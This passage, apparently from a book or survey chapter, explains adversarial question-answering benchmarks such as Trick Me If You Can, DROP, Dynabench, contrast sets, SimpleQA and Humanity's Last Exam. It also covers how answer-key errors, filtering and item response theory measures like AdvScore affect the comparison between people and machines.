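Wallace and colleagues examined the editing histories of 100 randomly chosen questions to find out what had made them hard for the machines. They identified six kinds of difficulty, and a question could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Kind of difficulty | Share | Example | Correct answer | Machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
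| Paraphrase | 38% | "Self-inflicted method of death", where a training question had "the taking of one's own life" | Suicide | Arthur Miller |
| New clue | 26% | A critic praised this play for getting the price of a dozen eggs right | *The Little Foxes* | – |
| Several steps | 25% | Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech at a monument to this man | Abraham Lincoln | Martin Luther King Jr. |
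| Combining familiar clues | 15% | This man died at the Battle of the Thames, and his brother Tenskwatawa lost influence over their tribe | Tecumseh | Battle of Tippecanoe |
| Misleading type of answer | 7% | Film-makers edited this man into *Contact*; he is a US president who played the saxophone on television | Bill Clinton | Don Cheadle |
| Logic or calculation | 5% | This number is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae | 450 | Battle of Thermopylae |

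Wallace and colleagues count a question as involving reasoning if answering it takes several steps, requires combining clues, or uses logic or calculation. At most 45 of the 100 questions involve reasoning, and the number may be lower because some questions may have more than one of these labels.

The Spartan question is the clearest test of reasoning, because after finding a passage about Thermopylae, the machine still has to take the number 300 from it and add 150. But such questions made up only a twentieth of the sample.

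The Lincoln question has two steps, from the speech to the Lincoln Memorial and from the memorial to Lincoln. But a machine may have a passage about Lincoln that mentions the speech, which would let it skip the first step, much as a simple model could on HotpotQA. Whether the question tests reasoning therefore depends on what the machine has stored. The same is true of people, since many players will remember where King spoke.

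The question about the Shawnee leader Tecumseh tests the more basic skill of using a fact in reverse. The machine had trained on a question that said Tecumseh died at a certain battle and had the Battle of the Thames as its answer. Now it had to go from the battle to the man. People who know the fact can usually use it in both directions, so the machine's failure suggests that it hadn't stored the fact very flexibly.

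Paraphrases don't usually require reasoning, but they test whether a machine can recognise the same meaning in different words, which is part of comprehension. A machine that answers "suicide" to one wording and "Arthur Miller" to another has probably learned the words of the first clue and not their meaning. The machine's answer to the Clinton question also shows a failure to understand. The actor Don Cheadle is a reasonable guess from the opening, but the question ends by asking for an American president.

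New clues mainly test whether the machine has read the right things. Neither a machine nor a person can use the remark about the price of eggs without having come across it before. In their workshop paper, Wallace and colleagues left such clues out of the analysis because they "trivially break systems". In the full study, they included them and welcomed the variety they added. About a quarter of the sample had new clues, so the contest organisers were wrong to assume that familiar answers would rule out missing information as a cause of mistakes.

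Some of the new clues were common knowledge. One described the answer as the man on the one-dollar bill, a fact that most Americans know but that was missing from the machines' training data. Quizbowl writers usually avoid such obvious clues. A machine that misses one lacks everyday knowledge, which is a more interesting weakness than being unfamiliar with a particular critic.

### What limits the result

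The method depends heavily on the writers. Those in the study were experienced volunteers competing for prizes. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, describe a repeat of the exercise in 2023 with newer machines. They found 57 per cent of the trivia experts' questions acceptable, compared with 38 per cent of the college students'. Some writers resorted to vague questions that nobody could answer. Of the 184 questions the organisers used in a contest, 73 stumped every human team and every machine.

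The press release exaggerates when it calls the original collection "1,213 computer-stumping questions". Writers could submit questions that the machine still answered correctly, and the deep averaging network got nearly a third of the first-round questions right by the end.

The comparison between people and machines is also unequal. Writers could revise a question until the machine failed, but they didn't do the same with a human player. If they had revised questions in response to a quiz champion's guesses, they could probably have produced plenty that the champion would miss. The results show that people could answer many questions that the machines of 2018 couldn't, so those machines fell short of the "minimum bar". But the results don't show how much better people were at quizbowl in general.

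Wallace and colleagues thought a system that mastered their questions would demonstrate "more robust language understanding". That is plausible for the paraphrases and calculations, but a system could also improve substantially if it were given more literary criticism and more German text. The machines they tested are now obsolete, and Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) found in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that the questions had become much less effective at separating people from machines by 2024.

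Writers still use the method against newer systems. For the tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel*, they wrote questions that would be hard for people and machines in different ways. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI player buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's human teammates immediately asked to mute it. Overall, the 16 AI players, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got between 30 and 80 per cent of the questions right.

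## Altered, filtered and model-tested questions

The quizbowl writers who watched a machine answer as they typed needed skill and a lot of patience. Other researchers looked for methods that would work on existing benchmarks or with ordinary paid workers. Some added misleading text to a passage, some removed every question that a machine could answer, and some changed a question just enough to change its answer. The makers of tests for large language models later adopted the filtering and had the same problems with it.

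### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) started from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game, and a model called BiDAF correctly answered Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

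The new sentence resembles the question but is about a different number and a different event, so it doesn't affect the right answer. A program wrote such sentences. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then took a false answer, "Central Park", from a prepared list and combined them into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected any sentence that conflicted with the right answer. Finally, the program tried the remaining versions on the model and kept the most damaging one.

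Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst result from up to five versions, which gives people up to five chances to make an unrelated mistake. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29 on average. For four of the models, they also searched for strings of ten words that didn't have to make sense, which brought those models' average down to 6.7.

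This is good evidence that the models matched words, even on a benchmark that had held up fairly well when researchers hid the question or the passage. Adding a misleading sentence is less useful as a permanent test, because the sentence always comes last and a model trained on such paragraphs could learn to ignore the last sentence.

### Keeping what the machine gets wrong

Adversarial filtering means collecting many questions and keeping only those that a chosen model answers wrongly. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the filter while people were writing. Paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages full of numbers, many of them reports of American football games, and could submit a question only if the model BiDAF got it wrong. One passage says that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. When asked how much more the painting sold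 for than the estimate, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million".

On the resulting set of 96,567 questions, the best existing system scored 32.7 F1 and human experts scored 96.4. A new model that could count, add and subtract reached 47.0. BiDAF copies its answers from the passage, so it fails on almost any question that needs subtraction, and Dua and colleagues had also shown the workers examples of questions that need arithmetic. The filter therefore pushed workers towards the skill the benchmark was meant to test, though not every filter will do this.

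*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens as the model improves. In three experiments, one for each model, workers wrote questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the passage, and the model gave its own answer. If the two answers shared too few words, the question went into the collection. Otherwise the worker tried again. Each experiment produced 12,000 questions.

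| Model to beat | Attempts that beat it | Questions that another person could answer | Human score (F1) | Exact answers by a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59% | 88% | 78.5 | 11.6% |
| BERT | 47% | 85% | 76.9 | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | 44% | 83% | 73.7 | 16.1% |

Stronger models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were also harder for people. The last column shows a weakness in the method. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original BERT had no exact answers on these questions, because they were selected for beating it, but its retrained copies got almost a fifth of them right. Some of the questions had therefore beaten BERT only because of chance in one training run.

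The questions also become less difficult as models improve. RoBERTa, with suitable training, scored 73.2 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score. Sung and colleagues later devised a measure, AdvScore, to track this kind of decline in difficulty.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, proposed renewing tests in rounds as models improve. On their website, people try to fool a current model and other people check the successful attempts. Researchers then train a better model, partly on the new examples, and the next round begins. The main measure is the share of all examples that fooled the model and passed the human check. It was 34 per cent for question answering after two rounds, and 44 per cent for recognising hate speech after four. In the hate speech project, the models from later rounds did best on the examples from every round.

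A person who sees the machine's reply and tries again resembles Turing's interrogator more closely than a fixed list of questions does. But the machine's error rate then depends on who asks the questions. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool the models much more often than paid workers did.

### Small edits that change the answer

Jia and Liang kept the right answer the same and checked whether the machine's answer changed. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead made small edits that changed the right answer, and checked whether the machine's answer changed to match. The Winograd schemas use the same idea, but Gardner and colleagues applied it to ten existing benchmarks.

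An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every version right. In one passage, a woman meets a former lover who is "now a dissolute alcoholic", and a question asks whether he is likely to drink every other night. The edited passage says that he "keeps very healthy habits", which makes the answer no. In the DROP dataset, the researchers changed "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events.

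| Benchmark | Task | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistent sets | People, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% | – |
| Quoref | Working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% | – |
| IMDb | Deciding whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% | 94.3 and 93.9 |

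The film reviews show most clearly what went wrong, because there are only two possible verdicts and each review has one edited version, which reverses the correct verdict. The model misjudged 6.2 per cent of the originals and 15.8 per cent of the edited reviews. These add up to 22.0 per cent, almost exactly the share of pairs in which it got at least one version wrong, so it hardly ever got both wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it must have missed the change and given both versions the same verdict.

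The human scores are not fully independent, because the researchers tested themselves, though never on examples they had written. The drop of almost seven points on Quoref suggests that some of its edited passages were harder or less clear.

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing, because watching a model's answers would have drawn the editors towards that model's peculiarities. They also noted that failing a contrast set shows that a model lacks part of the skill, but passing doesn't show that it has the whole skill, because no one can write every possible edit.

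### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, language models did so well on older trivia benchmarks that the scores no longer separated them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factoid questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This is a mild filter, since the other three models could be right. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the question stayed only if the two agreed.

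OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the first models tested on SimpleQA, got 42.7 per cent right. SimpleQA counts "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, which allows a penalty for wrong guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *p* points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*). For an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, *p* is 1, which gives Watson's threshold of 50 per cent. If *p* is 9, the threshold is 90 per cent, and Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested would have scored below zero.

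*Humanity's Last Exam* covers much harder academic material. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models of the day answered correctly, then had experts review the rest. According to Epoch AI, a research group, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The January 2025 version had 3,000 questions and the later one has 2,500. Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also used models with web search to flag questions whose answers might be easy to look up. People checked the flagged questions, removed those whose answers were easy to find, and replaced some of them.

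In early 2025, Scale AI announced that current models had answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly. By April 2025, the top model on Scale AI's leaderboard for questions without images, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), scored 18.6 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent using tools.

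These three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions changed and the last model could use tools. The first results were also artificially low, since a model used as a filter should score close to zero on the questions that remain, however much it knows. They were therefore a poor measure of the gap between machines and experts. Fable 5.2's 74.2 per cent doesn't have that problem. Specialists wrote the questions to be difficult, and removing the most searchable ones makes it unlikely that simple look-ups explain the result.

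### Wrong answers in the key

A question with a wrong answer in the key easily gets through an adversarial filter. If the machine gives the right answer, that answer doesn't match the key, so the machine appears to have failed the question.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key. The model answers 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly and never happens to match a wrong key. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so 21 per cent of the final test is faulty. More generally, if *e* is the share of faulty drafts and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the faulty share after filtering is

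*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

If the model's accuracy rises to 95 per cent, just over half of the questions in the final test are faulty. Checking by people therefore becomes more important as the model improves.

For SimpleQA, this checking worked fairly well. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions and traced 28 of the disagreements, about 3 per cent of the sample, to real faults. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, but the car had been there in two different years. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) still found enough wrong answers, repetition and imbalance between topics to justify a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts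 that were correct.

Few people can check the answer to a research-level physics problem, whereas anyone with a search engine can check when a car was on show. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had an answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, solving a question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

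Physics may not be typical of the whole exam, but if it were, a perfect answerer would score only about 84 per cent, and Fable 5.2's result would be much closer to the maximum than it looks. The prizes probably added to the errors in the answer key, because they rewarded questions that models were marked wrong on, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is mistaken.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68 per cent on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). If the refined answer key is sound, the model missed about a third of the questions mainly because of its own errors, not faults in the key.

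### What selection does to a test

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that selecting questions because a model got them wrong distorts the comparison between models. Correcting the answer key doesn't address this objection. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but miss a different 20. If the test consists of the 20 that the first model missed, the first scores zero and the second gets full marks, although they were equally accurate on the full set. A developer could therefore climb the rankings with a model that makes just as many mistakes, as long as it makes them on different questions.

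OpenAI's researchers had filtered SimpleQA's questions with their own models and worried that this made the test unfairly hard for those models, so they also tested Claude, from their competitor Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 per cent right and GPT-4o 38.2 per cent, so Claude clearly didn't benefit much from being left out of the filter. But Claude also declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions, which makes a small advantage hard to rule out.

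Bowman and Dahl also argue that a filter removes questions testing skills that the chosen model has already mastered. A test of reading should include those skills, because the next model may lack them. They would prefer large, carefully checked test sets that cover the whole task. Detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80 to 81. They admit that such test sets are expensive, and estimate that 500,000 well-checked examples would cost over $1 million.

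Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how trying to fool a model changes the questions people write. They randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the workers used the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions on each passage they saw and received the same basic pay. Those in the first two groups also earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

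The workers soon avoided the kinds of questions the model was good at answering. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Bowman and Dahl had warned about this loss of coverage, and the random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything except the model.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models separately on each kind of question, using about 11,300 each time, and tested them on 12 outside benchmarks. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it, and by more than ten points on six of them. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on three of the benchmarks. The middle column of scores is for training on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to try to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.

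| Model trained | Outside benchmark | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| BERT | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| BERT | DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| RoBERTa | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| RoBERTa | DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

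The questions that had fooled BERT were the worst training material in almost every row of the results. The main exception is RoBERTa on DROP, a benchmark that is itself adversarial and full of arithmetic. Training on adversarial questions also usually helped on other adversarial benchmarks, including the three from *Beat the AI*, where RoBERTa gained between 6 and 10 points. This training seems to have prepared models for more questions of the same kind, not for reading in general.

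However, these results are about training, and a question that makes poor training material can still be a fair test. A driving examiner may reasonably concentrate on difficult junctions, even though learners also need to practise on easier roads. The change in what people asked about is a more serious problem for a test because it affects what the score covers.

Kiela and colleagues, who included Kaushik, defended the method but had already accepted that relying only on adversarial questions could produce an unnatural collection. They recommended mixing them with ordinary questions, and results from Bartolo and colleagues support this. RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, but only 72.1 after training on 10,000 questions written to fool it. When they added those adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, the model's SQuAD score no longer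 fell, and it still did much better on adversarial questions than it had after training on SQuAD alone.

Kiela and colleagues suggested using several different models as the opponent, to avoid depending on one model's weaknesses. They would also keep the questions from every round and add good ordinary test sets, so that new models could not lose old skills unnoticed. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional adversarial contests alongside an ordinary benchmark, so the two sides disagree more about which kind of test should come first than about practice.

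Which flaws are tolerable also depends on the purpose of the test. In the Manchester paradigm, the questioner wants to probe a machine's abilities, so an unnatural mix of questions is acceptable, but an unfair ranking of two machines or a wrong answer key is not.

Kiela and colleagues did not fully solve the problem of future models. A group of today's models can stand in for later ones only if they are already fairly good, and the researchers admitted that nothing guarantees this. They also acknowledged that adversarial examples cost more, at about $1.00 each in one collection compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary ones, but they thought the extra cost could be worthwhile if adversarial tests lasted longer. GLUE, an ordinary set of language tasks, was of little use within a year. Humanity's Last Exam has done somewhat better. After 22 months, the leading models still miss about a quarter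 of it, though errors in the answer key may account for some of those misses.

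## Measuring whether a question separates people from machines

A benchmark can stop being useful long before any machine gets full marks on it. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2020) explain why by comparing a leaderboard, which ranks systems by their benchmark scores, with a trivia tournament. Both exist to find the best player, and a question doesn't help with that if everyone can answer it (the capital of Poland) or if no one can (the oldest north-facing kosher restaurant).

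### The effective share of questions

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger use the symbol ρ for the effective share, the proportion of a test's questions that can separate the players. In the 2023 contest, no player answered 73 of the 184 adversarial questions correctly, so ρ was at most 0.60.

Wrong answer keys also reduce ρ, by an amount that depends on the difficulty of the question. An error has no effect if nobody could answer the question, but in a question of medium difficulty it removes one that might have decided the ranking. Tournament editors therefore "focus on the bubble", checking most carefully the questions likely to separate the top teams.

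The lower ρ is, the more questions a test needs. Suppose two systems are each right about half the time on the useful questions, and one is better by one percentage point. Over *n* useful questions, the better system leads by 0.01*n* answers on average. If the systems succeed and fail independently, the standard deviation of that lead is about √(*n*/2). The better system comes out ahead 95 per cent of the time if its average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

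*n* = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 13,500.

The whole test needs *n*/ρ questions, or about 54,000 if only a quarter of them are useful.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's simulation gave much smaller figures of 2,500 questions if all are useful and 15,000 if a quarter are. The published paper doesn't state what difference in accuracy these figures assume. An earlier version by Boyd-Graber (2019) mentions one percentage point, but by the calculation above both figures fit a difference of about two points. The figures are probably also rounded, since cutting ρ to a quarter should multiply the test size by four, but 15,000 is six times 2,500.

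Two systems that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones right, which makes them easier to rank than this calculation suggests. If exactly one of them was right on a tenth of the useful questions, about 2,700 useful questions would be enough. Many real tests still have too few. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite an analysis which found that a 2002 test set from the Text Retrieval Conference could not reliably separate systems less than seven points apart.

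Even a clear lead may mean little. The language model XLNet-123 scored almost four points higher than the original XLNet on SQuAD. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger examined 100 questions on which the newer model did better and judged about two-thirds of these wins spurious. In 56 cases, the two models' answers were essentially identical.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger estimate that quizbowl's ρ is nearly 1 because players can buzz at different clues. The estimate is plausible, but they did not measure ρ.

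### Skill, difficulty and discriminability

The effective share treats each question as either useful or useless. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, measures usefulness by degrees. It estimates each player's skill and each question's difficulty together, from a record of who answered what correctly. The two-parameter version also gives each question a discriminability, which describes how sharply it separates more skilled players from less skilled ones. If *s* is a player's skill, *d* a question's difficulty and γ its discriminability, the player's chance of answering correctly is

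*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s* − *d*))).

A player whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The table shows how quickly that chance changes on either side of that point.

| Discriminability (γ) | Skill 1 below difficulty | Skill equal to difficulty | Skill 1 above difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 50% | 52% |

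With a discriminability of 0.1, the better player has almost no advantage.

A program estimates each player's skill and each question's difficulty by starting with rough values and adjusting them until the formula predicts the recorded answers as well as possible. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that counting failures isn't enough, because difficulty depends on how capable the players who failed were, as well as how many there were. The formula uses only the difference between skill and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero, and a skill of 1 has meaning only relative to the other players and questions in the data.

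Sung and colleagues use three questions about Georgia to show that a hard question and an ambiguous one can have similar success rates. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear, and "What U.S. state has Atlanta as its capital?" is easy and clear. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. If the answer key accepts only one capital, a knowledgeable player may well give the other, so people might miss this question as often as the one about Tbilisi's founder. But knowing more helps players name the founder and doesn't help them guess which Georgia the writer meant, so the ambiguous question should have a discriminability near zero.

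The formula handles such questions awkwardly. If discriminability is exactly zero, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If only a fifth of players get an ambiguous question right, whatever their skill, the program has to combine a small discriminability with a very high difficulty. With γ at 0.1, the difficulty would be about 14 points above an average player's skill. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates are unstable when discriminability is close to zero.

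In *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) tried one remedy by giving each question a third number that caps everyone's chance of answering it correctly. Their example is "who was the first president" with the answer Rajendra Prasad, which a player can get right only by guessing that the question is about India.

"Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative" tested item response theory on 1.9 million answers from 161 systems to 11,873 SQuAD questions. Rankings by estimated skill were somewhat more consistent across samples of questions than rankings by accuracy, especially when the samples were small. When only a few questions could be used to rank new systems, choosing the most discriminating ones worked better than choosing at random, but choosing the hardest ones worked worse. This suggests that an adversarial test shouldn't be judged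 by its difficulty alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues also allowed discriminability to be negative, which means that weaker systems do better on the question than stronger ones. The question with the most negative value was "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", for which the answer key gives "demand for higher quality housing increased" as the answer. In a sample of 60 questions, those with negative discriminability were faulty much more often than those in most of the other groups, but the three people who judged the questions agreed only modestly about which were faulty.

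### AdvScore, term by term

An adversarial question has to separate people from machines, not just strong players from weak ones. It should also be clear, and choosing questions because machines get them wrong doesn't guarantee that. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that a filtering program called AFLite kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed.

AdvScore, which Sung and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, uses item response theory to measure how well a question meets these requirements. For each question, it combines three quantities:

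AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin μ is the difference between a skilled person's chance of answering correctly and a skilled machine's. Skilled players are those above their group's average, and the calculation uses their mean skill. A margin of 0.17 means a typical above-average person is 17 percentage points more likely to be right than a typical above-average machine.

The discount δ is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. It measures how much the chances of success vary among experts, defined as people at least one standard deviation above the human average. Since δ can't exceed 0.5, it can reduce the score by at most a third.

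The bonus κ rewards discriminability. Sung and colleagues start from a question's *information*, γ²*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest for players with an even chance of success. They add this up over all possible levels of skill, which looks complicated but has a simple result. As skill rises, *p* increases at the rate γ*p*(1 − *p*), so the information is γ times that rate. The total increase in *p*, from 0 to 1, is 1, and the total information is therefore just γ. The bonus becomes

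κ = 1 − e^(−γ),

which is always below 1, so it can never quite double the score.

Two invented questions illustrate how the terms work together. Both have a difficulty of 0.5, but one is sharp and the other is vague. In this example, a typical skilled person has a skill of 1, a typical skilled machine has 0, and two human experts have 1.25 and 1.75.

| | Sharp question (γ = 2) | Vague question (γ = 0.1) |
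|---|---|---|
| Person's chance of success | 73% | 51% |
| Machine's chance of success | 27% | 49% |
| Margin μ | 0.46 | 0.025 |
| Expert disagreement δ | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Bonus κ | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| AdvScore | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The vague question gets a low score, as it should, but the discount contributes almost nothing to this. It lowers the vague question's score by less than 1 per cent and the sharp question's by 5 per cent. The formula calculates disagreement from the experts' *predicted* chances, which are all close to 50 per cent on a vague question. On a sharp question, a small difference in skill produces a larger difference in predicted chances. As written, the discount therefore mostly penalises questions for separating experts from one another. A direct measure of how often experts gave different answers would fit its purpose better.

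### AdvQA and three older sets

Sung and colleagues also created a new set of trivia questions, AdvQA. In spring 2023, five experienced trivia writers produced 399 questions while watching the answers of several small models and the passages that search programs had found. An editor revised the questions and removed weak ones. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played against machines, and the organisers dropped more questions that players had criticised, leaving 182. In total, 172 people, 165 of them paid online workers, supplied 1,839 answers.

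The table compares AdvQA with three other sets. Quizbowl writers composed the questions from *Trick Me If You Can* while a machine guessed the answers. FM2 consists of true-or-false claims, and Bamboogle contains two-step questions such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?" The ten models included GPT-4, several versions of Llama and an older retrieval system.

| Question set | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Bonus κ | AdvScore |
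|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| *Trick Me* | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The AdvQA row gives 0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93 ≈ 0.30, and rounding in the margin can explain the difference from 0.31. The paper's text gives a margin of 0.13 for *Trick Me*, but that must be a slip, because only the table's 0.09 produces a final score of 0.13.

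AdvQA's bonus corresponds to a discriminability of roughly 2.7, compared with 0.8 for *Trick Me* and 0.25 for FM2. FM2's low figure isn't surprising, because the formula assumes that a weak enough player's chance of answering correctly falls to zero, but anyone can get half of FM2's true-or-false claims right by guessing.

AdvQA has the highest AdvScore, but its writers had an advantage. Sung and colleagues told them beforehand how the questions would be judged, and awarded prizes of $500, $250 and $100 for the highest AdvScores. The other sets' writers were not competing on this measure. AdvQA's score shows that people can write questions that do well on AdvScore, but not that AdvQA is better by some independent standard.

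One of AdvQA's successful questions asks what play you get by taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Sung and colleagues classify the question as a test of common sense and conclude that common sense was a particular weakness of the models. But only eight of AdvQA's questions have that label, and this one seems to need knowledge of American colleges at least as much as common sense.

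### One scale for people and machines

The sign of AdvScore is less informative about a single question than it seems. Sung and colleagues allow only positive discriminability, so more skill always means a better chance of answering correctly. If the typical skilled person is more skilled than the typical skilled machine, the formula predicts that the person will do better on every question in the set, and if the machine is more skilled, every margin is negative. This would explain why all the AdvQA questions had positive scores.

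It also makes some of the Bamboogle results look odd. On a question about the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, people were right 45 per cent of the time and the models 17 per cent, yet the question's AdvScore was −0.365, among the lowest quoted. Sung and colleagues present this as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A better explanation is that the single scale can't represent a question that is easier for people in a set that is otherwise easier for machines.

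*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a model that can give people and machines different profiles of strengths. It places players and questions on a kind of map, and a player is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than overall skill alone would predict.

The people in the sample matter as much as the questions. In the earlier example, the machine had a 27 per cent chance of answering the sharp question, and the margin was 0.46 with a typical human skill of 1. If the sample had consisted of weaker players with a typical skill of −0.5, their chance would have been 12 per cent and the margin −0.15. The same question would then no longer count as adversarial, even with the same machine.

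The sets are hard to compare because different groups of people answered them. The Bamboogle answers came from 165 paid online workers, while the AdvQA answers also included those of expert teams, whose members could pool their knowledge. Sung and colleagues quote one person who answered "No idea" to the Bamboogle question of who directed the highest grossing film. Machines that outscore paid workers on a set might not outscore quiz champions on it.

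Sung and colleagues acknowledge that collecting expert answers is expensive and suggest that models could help choose which questions people need to check. They also point out that AdvScore ignores confidence, so a machine's wrong answer counts the same whether its confidence was low or high.

### How fast the questions aged

A measure of the gap between people and machines can show when an adversarial set has stopped working. Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. The *Trick Me* questions had the highest score in 2020, but their score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 had negative scores from 2022 onwards. AdvQA's score fell the least and was the highest in 2024.

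The *Trick Me* result is the most interesting because its questions were written to defeat systems from 2018. They still had a positive score in 2024, so they remained somewhat useful, but much of what had made them hard for the 2018 systems was no longer hard for later models. We can't tell from the scores whether later models had become better at interpreting the clues or had read more, possibly including the questions, which had been public for years.

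The starting point is also weak because the only model in the 2020 group was DPR, a neural retrieval system, so the first score describes the gap between people and one kind of machine. AdvQA didn't exist until 2023, and its scores for earlier years come from giving the new questions to old models. It had also had much less time than the *Trick Me* questions to leak into training data.

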